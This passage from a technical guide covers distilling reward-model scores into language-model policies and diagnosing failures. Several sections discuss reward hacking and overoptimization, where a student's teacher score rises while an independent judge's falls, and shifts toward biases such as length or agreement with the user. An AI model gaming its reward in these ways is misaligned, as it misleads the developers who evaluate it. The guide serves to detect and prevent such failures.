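Kim and colleagues tested both DPO and regression to scores, and the regression makes their experiments more relevant to distillation. The student was Llama 3 8B Instruct, which scored 31.97 on AlpacaEval 2 before training, and the teacher was ArmoRM. One method distills the teacher with the KL distance described earlier. It samples new responses in every round but always uses the original model as the reference, so only the source of the responses changes.

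They also modified REBEL, whose reference moves in every round. Before each regression, the modified version subtracts $\gamma_c\log(\pi_k/\pi_0)$ from the teacher's score, where $\pi_k$ is the current policy and $\pi_0$ the original one. This term is a multiple of the reward that the policy has already learned, and subtracting it limits how far repeated rounds can push the policy.

| Method | Several passes over fixed responses | Fresh responses, round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
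|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.26 | 39.83 | 45.44 | – |
| Distillation, fixed reference | 36.45 | 37.89 | 43.99 | – |
| REBEL, moving reference | 33.85 | 40.84 | 43.81 | 42.90 |
| REBEL, modified | – | 39.02 | 42.67 | 44.07 |

With a fixed reference, training on fresh responses raised the distilled student's score by six points between the first and third rounds. That student finished more than seven points above the one that made three passes over fixed responses. This is good evidence that the source of responses can limit distillation even when the reference stays the same.

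The ten-point difference for REBEL is harder to interpret. The "fresh" responses in the first round also come from the original model, yet that round alone scored seven points higher than five passes over fixed responses. Overfitting or a different choice of $\beta$ might explain those seven points, but better coverage can't. REBEL's score fell after the third round while the modified version's kept rising, which is consistent with Kim and colleagues' warning about moving references, but the changes are only about a point.

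*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) also finds that coverage explains only part of the advantage of online training. Offline methods such as DPO need better coverage to keep the policy near the reference effectively. But online training still did better in experiments that used the same regularizer for both.

### What each remedy repairs

| Remedy | Starting point | Reference probabilities | Training responses |
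|---|---|---|---|
| Better supervised fine-tuning | Repairs | Repairs | Repairs, if the new model writes them |
| A stronger model as the reference | – | Repairs, if compatible | – |
| Updating the reference policy | – | Repairs gradually | – |
| Sampling online | – | – | Repairs, once good responses appear |
| Adding a stronger model's responses | – | – | Repairs |
| Dropping the reference policy | – | Removes | – |

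Better supervised fine-tuning is the only remedy that helps with all three jobs, and it also reduces the effect of teacher errors. If new demonstrations raised B's probability from 0.1% to 5%, with A at 50% and C at 45%, a $\beta$ of 0.42 would give B half the probability. A teacher error of 1 would then multiply the odds by 11 instead of 500. However, a person or a stronger model has to write the demonstrations.

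Updating the reference doesn't bring this benefit. In the rare-response example at $\beta=1$, exact regression with a moving reference takes seven rounds to give B more than half the probability. If the teacher repeats an error of 1 in every round, by then the error has multiplied the odds by $e^7$, about 1,100. Updating is safer if the teacher also improves between rounds, for example by training on labels for the new responses.

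Online sampling helps most when good responses are uncommon but not extremely rare. Fisch and colleagues cite evidence that online methods do particularly well when high-reward responses have a low probability under the starting model. But the teacher can reward a response only after the student produces it, and B appears only once in a thousand samples. With a fixed reference and $\beta=1$, even unlimited online training would leave B at 0.4%.

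A stronger model's responses solve the discovery problem immediately, but they have the same ceiling if the reference stays weak. If these responses appear only in pairs with one another, the loss also doesn't directly constrain how likely they become relative to the student's usual responses. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) raises a related problem with DPO, whose training pairs now often come from other models and may omit the reference's most likely response. Its method adds a penalty on that response. In distillation, the training set can pair the stronger model's responses with some of the student's usual ones, since the teacher can score both.

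Dropping the reference policy, as DRDO and SimPO do, removes the limit it places on the trained policy, but also its protection against unreadable text. Liu and colleagues show that an otherwise unchanged DPO loss without a reference has an optimal policy proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, which treats all strings as equally likely before the reward is applied. For one good ten-token string to get half the probability against the roughly $10^{47}$ others, its score would have to exceed theirs by about $108\beta$, and the required gap grows with length. Training usually stops long before this optimum, so the SFT starting point keeps the text readable. In their experiment, the version without a reference scored 12.84, compared with 16.25 for DPO, and its responses were about twice as long.

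SimPO adds length normalization and a target margin, and performs better. Yuan and colleagues found that it beat DPO for all four students, but they tried only two values of $\beta$ for DPO, 0.01 and 0.1. Pan and colleagues searched seven values and found that SimPO did better on the two SFT models and DPO did slightly better on the two Instruct models. The Instruct models had trained on their own responses, which differed less in length within each pair, so Pan and colleagues suspect that length normalization had less to correct.

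## Finding out whether the teacher, the fit or the reference policy is at fault

A distilled policy can give poor answers because its teacher was wrong, because it didn't match the teacher, or because its reference policy rarely writes good answers. Each fault needs a different remedy, and the training loss alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

For two responses to the same prompt, let $\Delta$ be the true reward gap, $b$ the teacher's gap and $a$ the policy's implicit gap. Then

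$$\underbrace{\Delta-a}_{\text{total error}}=\underbrace{(\Delta-b)}_{\text{teacher error}}+\underbrace{(b-a)}_{\text{fitting error}}.$$

Suppose the true gap is 2, the teacher's gap is 0 and the implicit gap is 0.1. The total error of 1.9 is a teacher error of 2 plus a fitting error of −0.1. The policy matches its teacher almost perfectly, and longer training would make the result slightly worse by moving the implicit gap closer to 0.

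The teacher error and the fitting error can also cancel. If the true gap is 2 and the teacher's gap is 3.5, a policy with an implicit gap of 2 is exactly right because it only partly learned the teacher's exaggerated preference. A developer who averages squared errors over many pairs should therefore report the two errors separately, since their sum can be small even when both are large.

The reference policy doesn't appear in this identity because an implicit reward measures only a change from it. It appears once the gap is converted into the policy's relative probabilities:

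$$\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}+\frac{\Delta-(\text{teacher error})-(\text{fitting error})}{\beta}.$$

Even with both errors at zero, good answers can therefore stay rare, as they did with the weak reference policy in the previous section.

### Which pairs to measure

The training pairs make both errors look too small. The student may have memorized the teacher's scores for them, and the teacher may have memorized their labels. The first set of measurements should therefore use pairs whose prompts neither model trained on.

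A second set should use the trained policy's own responses, on which a teacher can be much less accurate. It is better to pair each of these with a response from the reference policy, because two samples from a policy that has settled on one kind of answer will have nearly the same score, however wrong that score is.

The following invented figures show how to read the results. Each is a typical size of error, in points of reward.

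| Teacher error, held-out | Fitting error, held-out | Teacher error, own responses | Fitting error, own responses | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.3 | The teacher is poor everywhere |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.4 | The teacher fails on the student's new text |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.8 | The student did not learn the scores |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.9 | The student's fit does not extend to its own text |
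| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | The reference policy, or a $\beta$ that is too large |

A developer needs a source for the true gap, such as a judge, whose scores may use a different scale from the teacher's. Multiplying the teacher's scores by a constant is equivalent to changing $\beta$, so the developer can find the constant that best matches them to the judge's, then measure the errors that remain.

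One human label per pair is not enough to measure that pair's true gap, but the teacher's gaps can be checked across groups of pairs. Among pairs where the teacher's gap is close to 2, people should choose the higher-scoring response about 88% of the time. If they choose it only 70% of the time, the true gaps in that group are closer to 0.85.

### Correlation and slope

Plotting the student's implicit gaps against the teacher's shows whether the student ranks responses as the teacher does and whether it has moved far enough from the reference policy. The correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, and the slope measures what fraction of the teacher's gap the student reproduces. If every implicit gap is a fifth of the teacher's, the correlation is 1 and the slope is 0.2. The student is then the policy that perfect distillation would produce with a $\beta$ five times as large.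 It needs more training or a smaller $\beta$, and a new teacher wouldn't help.

Noise in the teacher's new scores lowers both the slope and the correlation, even for a perfect student. Suppose the true gaps have a variance of 1 and each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A student that has learned the true gaps exactly will have a slope of 0.67 and a correlation of 0.82 against newly scored pairs. This effect corresponds to the loss floor described earlier, and averaging repeated scores reduces it. A few extreme gaps can instead raise the correlation and make a poor fit look good.

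A high correlation also doesn't show whether the teacher is right. Checking the student's implicit reward against preference labels doesn't settle the matter, because accuracy on those labels predicts quality poorly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) compared the ranking accuracy of implicit rewards with how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summaries. It found little or no relationship for DPO and SLiC, a related method with a hinge loss. IPO showed a weak relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The training loss didn't predict quality any better.

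### Log-probabilities of the better responses

A developer can track the probability that the policy gives to responses known to be good. If this probability collapses, the policy has moved it to other text, possibly text that no training pair contains. But a moderate fall is normal, even in successful training.

The reason is that the reference policy usually learned from the preferred responses during supervised fine-tuning, so those responses resemble its own samples. Averaged over samples from the reference policy, the change in log-probability is

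$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi),$$

which is never positive. In the example with responses A, B and C, where the best response rises from 0.30 to 0.59, the average log-probability still falls by 0.23.

Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates first rose as the preferred responses lost probability, then fell as those responses lost more. They conclude that some loss is necessary for improvement. It is therefore useful to sample from the policy to see where the probability went.

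In a toy experiment, a small recurrent network was trained on a single preference between two sequences. DPO, IPO and SLiC all reduced the probability of both sequences and moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data. As in the earlier example with W, L and N, the losses permit this because they constrain only the pairs in the data.

### Reward against KL divergence

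Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced a standard way to study an imperfect teacher. A fixed "gold" reward model takes the place of people and labels the data for a second reward model, the proxy. They then optimize a policy against the proxy and watch the gold score. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score follows

$$R(d)=d\,(p-q\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

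where $p$ and $q$ are fitted constants that depend on the size of the proxy and its dataset. The curve peaks at $d=e^{p/q-1}$ and returns to zero at a distance $e$ times as large, where the KL divergence is 7.4 times its value at the peak. If the best policy has a KL divergence of 5, the formula predicts that the whole gain will be gone by about 37.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it was unclear whether it would show the same curve. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using three losses and seven values of $\beta$, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Performance rose and then fell as KL divergence increased under all three losses. When $\beta$ was small, most runs peaked within the first quarter of one pass over the data.

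The formula above also fitted the win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the experiments are good evidence that win rates rise and then fall as $d$ increases, but not for this particular equation. IPO stayed closer to the reference policy at the same $\beta$ and deteriorated less. Distillation uses the same squared loss as IPO with different targets, but the experiments did not test it.

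Later papers disagree about the cause of DPO's decline. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) treats it as overfitting to the training set, which differs from exploiting a reward model because no reward model scores the policy's new responses. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports an explanation from the work on TR-DPO, which updates the reference during training. In that explanation, DPO's loss flattens as the implicit gap grows, so it does little to resist further drift. The loss's curvature with respect to the gap is 0.25 at a gap of 0 and 0.0003 at a gap of 8.

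Flatness can't be the whole explanation, because IPO's squared loss has constant curvature and still showed a hump. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, address the mismatch between stored data and the changing policy. They use importance sampling to reweight the stored examples to compensate for this mismatch, and they report that it helps most when regularization is weak.

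Distillation can suffer from either problem, and the teacher's scores help tell which. If the judge's score falls as KL divergence grows, a developer can have the teacher score the same responses. If the teacher's score keeps rising, that suggests teacher error. If it falls too, the fit on the training pairs has failed to generalize to the text the student has drifted to.

The curves can also show how two ways of optimizing toward the same teacher differ. In their online runs with the ground-truth judge as the teacher, Sun and colleagues found that reward rose faster with the KL distance than with the squared distance, while the KL divergence from the reference policy grew more slowly. Since the teacher and the reference policy were the same, the difference must come from the optimization. A high KL divergence is not a fault in itself, because it tends to be larger for longer responses and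 a weak reference policy has to change a lot before it becomes good.

### The teacher's score against an independent judge

Researchers can make the same comparison at regular intervals during training. In the runs with a learned teacher, described earlier, the teacher's score rose while the judge's fell, which is the clearest sign of reward hacking. The comparison fails if the judge shares the teacher's bias, so a second reward model trained on similar data makes a poor judge.

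The judge's measure also has to be precise enough to detect a change. Sun and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter model on real chat prompts and another on synthetic prompts, with three runs of each. The judge's average score and win rate rose clearly during training and were higher for the model trained on real prompts. Scores on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, fluctuated so much that they hardly distinguished the two models. A flat benchmark score may therefore only reflect noise in the benchmark.

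Before training, the ranking test from the section on good teachers can expose some of the same faults. During training, a related measure shows whether the student is following its teacher. Cui and colleagues measured how the log-probability of the student's original responses changed, and compared the tenth that the teacher scored highest with the tenth it scored lowest. The highest-scored tenth gained 0.07 more than the lowest-scored tenth in their successful run, and about 26 more in the run that collapsed into repetition. The student in the collapsed run had learned its teacher's preferences, which rules out a poor fit as the cause.

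### Scores by response length

Length is the easiest bias to measure. Because the identity is a sum, any linear trend with length splits into the same terms. Suppose that for every 100 extra tokens, the judge's score rises by 0.2, the teacher's by 0.5 and the implicit reward by 0.6. The student then overvalues length by 0.4, with 0.3 coming from the teacher and 0.1 from the fit.

Rafailov and colleagues used length to predict the log-ratio of each policy's own responses. Length explained much more of the variation for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and more when the policy had to stay close to its reference. They suggest that a model relies on simple features when it has limited capacity or can't move far from its reference. In distillation, this means a student can acquire a stronger length bias than its teacher.

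Longer answers are sometimes better, so an upward slope alone doesn't prove bias, and the judge's slope has to be subtracted. Removing the length bias may not solve the problem. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to the 2.8-billion-parameter model's training, performance still rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, and the decline may have been worse.

*Reward Bias Substitution* gives a reason to expect this. It argues that correcting one bias can shift optimization to another, and this argument extends to DPO because any policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. (It does not extend directly to losses without a reference policy, such as SimPO.) After correcting for length, a developer should therefore repeat the measurement for features such as formatting, confident phrasing and agreement with the user.

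### Disagreement among teachers

If several reward models disagree strongly about the student's responses but agree about the held-out pairs, the student is probably producing text that no teacher scores reliably. Agreement about the student's responses is much weaker evidence that the teachers are reliable, because reward models often share a bias (see the section on ensembles).

### The best of many samples from the reference policy

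A developer can tell all three faults apart without training another model. For each prompt, they sample perhaps 100 responses from the reference policy and have both the judge and the teacher score them.

- If even the judge's favorite is poor, good responses are too rare under the reference policy.
- If the judge's favorite is good but the teacher's favorite is poor, the teacher is at fault.
- If the teacher's favorite is good but the trained student is still poor, the fault lies in the fit or in the choice of $\beta$.

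A more exact version predicts the result of perfect distillation. It weights each sampled response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the teacher's score, and averages the judge's scores using those weights. If ten samples contain A five times, B three times and C twice, a correct teacher at $\beta=1$ gives a prediction of 1.53, the average reward of the exact fit. A trained student that reaches only 1.2 has a fitting problem. The number of samples needed grows roughly as $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, so a policy with a KL divergence of 10 would need more than 20,000 samples per prompt.

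The best-of-many test has two weaknesses. A good response with a probability of 0.1% has about a 10% chance of appearing in 100 samples, so its absence proves little. Choosing the highest-scoring response also favors responses that the judge overrates. If 100 responses are equally good and the judge's scores contain random noise, the best score will be about 2.5 standard deviations of that noise too high.

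Cui and colleagues guarded against both problems when they tested whether on-policy distillation had taught students to solve new mathematics problems. They drew 256 answers per problem from the original and trained students. For problems that only the trained student had solved, they drew 768 more answers from the original student and checked the reasoning by hand. The original student could solve 73 problems, compared with 65 and 63 for students trained by two different teachers, and neither trained student solved a problem that the original could not.

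Training still made correct answers more frequent on most of the problems the original student could solve. The reference policy seems to have limited which problems the students could solve, while the teachers affected how often they solved them. These teachers were language models, but a scalar teacher also works by reweighting responses.

### Measuring single examples

Averages can hide a small group of damaging pairs. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, developed a score for individual pairs by comparing the teacher's gap $b$ with the model's implicit gap $a$. They consider three versions:

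$$M_1=|b-a|,\qquad M_+=b-a,\qquad M_{AP}=|b|-|a|.$$

$M_1$ is the size of the fitting error, and the average of its square is the distillation loss. $M_+$ keeps the error's sign, which suits methods like DPO that only push the gap upward. $M_{AP}$, called alignment potential, is high when the teacher has a clear preference and the model has hardly any.

They prefer $M_{AP}$ because of cases such as a pair in which the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the right one. The language model's own gap was −5.5, so it favored the right answer. $M_+$ is 11.7 for this pair, nearly seven times its average over the dataset, so the pair would rank as especially valuable for training. $M_{AP}$ is 0.7, below its average of about 1.3. GPT-4 checked the top tenth of pairs under each measure and agreed with the reward model's labels noticeably more often for the pairs selected by $M_{AP}$.

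| Teacher's gap | Implicit gap | $M_+$ | $M_{AP}$ | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | The model has not learned the preference |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | The model matches the teacher |
| 3 | −3 | 6 | 0 | The model and teacher contradict each other |
| 1 | 4 | −3 | −3 | The model exaggerates the preference |

$M_{AP}$ has the same value in the second and third rows, so it is a poor diagnostic on its own. The contradictions are the most interesting pairs for diagnosis. A developer can list the pairs with opposite signs and large gaps, then have a person or an independent judge check whether the teacher or the student is wrong.

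$M_{AP}$ worked well for selecting training data. Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B models on the 40% of pairs with the highest values, about 24,000 pairs. These beat versions trained on a random 40% by 2.5 and 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena-Hard. This supports training on pairs where the model is undecided, but is only indirect evidence about what causes a poor result.

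The implicit reward in these experiments also differs from the one used in distillation. Before training, every log-ratio is zero, so $M_{AP}$ equals the size of the teacher's gap. Huang and colleagues therefore used SimPO's reward, which needs no reference policy. SimPO's reward measures which response is already more likely under the model, whereas the log-ratio measures what training has changed. The result also depends on $\beta$, which they had to tune. When $\beta$ is very small, the ranking depends only on the teacher's gaps, and when it is very large, only on the model's.

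### Replacing the teacher with the judge

Once measurements suggest a cause, a controlled experiment can confirm it by changing one thing at a time. The most direct experiment treats a reward model's scores as the true rewards, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton did, as well as Fisch and colleagues. The true gap is then known for any response, including the student's own, so both errors can be computed exactly.

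The developer trains one student with a teacher learned from the judge's labels and another with the judge itself as the teacher. If the second student is much better, teacher error caused most of the damage. If both are poor, the fit or the reference policy is at fault. The test can't show whether the judge's preferences are good.

### Adding a known error

A developer can add an error of known size to the judge's scores and see how the student responds. If the error adds $c$ points per 100 tokens, the slope of the implicit reward against length should also rise by $c$ when the fit is exact. If the slope rises by less than $c$, the student underfits this feature, and if it rises by more than $c$, the student exaggerates it.

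For random errors, the experiment should include both noise that is redrawn each time a response is scored and errors that stay fixed for each response, since they affect the student differently, as described earlier. If a student trained on a real teacher behaves like the students trained with fixed errors, scoring the responses more times won't help.

Reversing preference labels in the teacher's training data tests both how the teacher learns from bad labels and how the student learns from the teacher, whereas changing the teacher's scores tests only the student. Deliberately added errors are simpler than real ones, which often depend on several features, so a student that tolerates random noise may still fail with an actual reward model.

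### Crossing teachers with reference policies

Testing a better teacher and a better reference policy separately can miss a fault that appears only when both are weak. Razin and colleagues found that the best teacher depends on the starting policy, so judging either alone can mislead. Training all four combinations of a strong or weak teacher with a strong or weak reference policy addresses this problem.

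Here the running example uses the original and weak reference policies from the previous section. The strong teacher is correct, and the weak teacher overrates C by 2. The table gives the average true reward after an exact fit.

| Reference policy | β | Strong teacher | Weak teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1.53 | 1.15 |
| Weak | 1 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Original | 1.44 | 1.42 | 1.13 |
| Weak | 0.161 | 1.50 | 0.01 |

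At $\beta=1$, the weak teacher makes the result about 0.4 worse with the original reference policy and 0.5 worse with the weak one, so the effects of the two faults are nearly additive. In the lower half, each $\beta$ would give B half the probability if the teacher were correct. There, the weak teacher makes the result 0.3 worse with the original reference policy and 1.5 worse with the weak one. The teacher's effect then depends on the reference policy, which statisticians call an interaction. It appears here only when $\beta$ varies with the reference policy, as it would if a developer tuned it, so the experiment should include both a shared $\beta$ and separately tuned values.

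All four students should first train on the same responses. Otherwise, changing the reference policy might also change the training data, and the test couldn't separate their effects. A second set of runs can then use each reference policy's own responses.

An interaction is also harder to measure than a simple difference. If the results of identical runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an interaction estimated from one run per combination has a standard deviation of 3 points. Four runs per combination would reduce that to 1.5 points.

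### Why model size is a poor substitute

Comparing a small model with a large one does not isolate the effect of the reference policy's strength, because the larger model usually also fits the scores more closely, writes different training responses and needs different settings. If the teacher starts from the same model as the student, the teacher changes too.

The baseline can also change. When Sun and colleagues used a learned teacher and the KL distance, the 70-billion-parameter model had a lower win rate than the 8-billion-parameter one, partly because each model's opponent was its own supervised fine-tuned version. The judge still scored the larger model's answers higher on average, at 5.50 compared with 5.36.

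Rafailov and colleagues found that their smallest model moved furthest from its reference policy and deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest was more resistant. This helps in choosing a model, but it doesn't show whether the smaller model deteriorated because of its reference policy, its capacity to fit the data or its tendency to rely on simple features. A cleaner comparison uses the same teacher and responses for every model size and reports reward at equal KL divergence. A developer can vary only the reference policy by keeping the model size fixed and changing the amount or quality of supervised fine-tuning.

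### From symptom to test

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's score rises on the student's responses while the judge's falls | Teacher error on new text | Use the judge as the teacher; the decline should disappear |
| Both scores fall on the student's responses while the training loss improves | The fit does not generalize | Add the student's own responses, scored by the same teacher, to the training pairs |
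| Implicit and teacher gaps correlate well, but the slope is far below 1 | Too little training, or noisy scores | Average repeated scores; if the slope stays low, train longer |
| The training error is tiny and the held-out error is large | Memorized scores | Stop earlier or add new prompts; the held-out error should fall |
| A closer fit makes the answers worse | A teacher error that the poor fit was hiding | Repeat with the judge as the teacher; a closer fit should now help |
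| Better responses lose a great deal of probability and quality falls | Probability moved to responses outside the pairs | Sample the policy, then add pairs that include what it now writes |
| The implicit reward rises faster with length than the teacher's score does | A length bias added by the fit | Train on pairs of equal length with the same teacher |
| The judge finds good answers among the reference policy's samples, but the teacher does not select them | Teacher error on ordinary responses | Select and train with the judge's scores instead |
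| Both errors are small, but good answers remain rare | A weak reference policy, or a $\beta$ that is too large | Lower $\beta$, then change only the reference policy |
| Hardly any of the reference policy's samples are good | Poor coverage | Add a stronger model's responses, scored by the same teacher |
| A teacher works with one reference policy and fails with another | An interaction between the two | Train all four combinations, with several runs of each |
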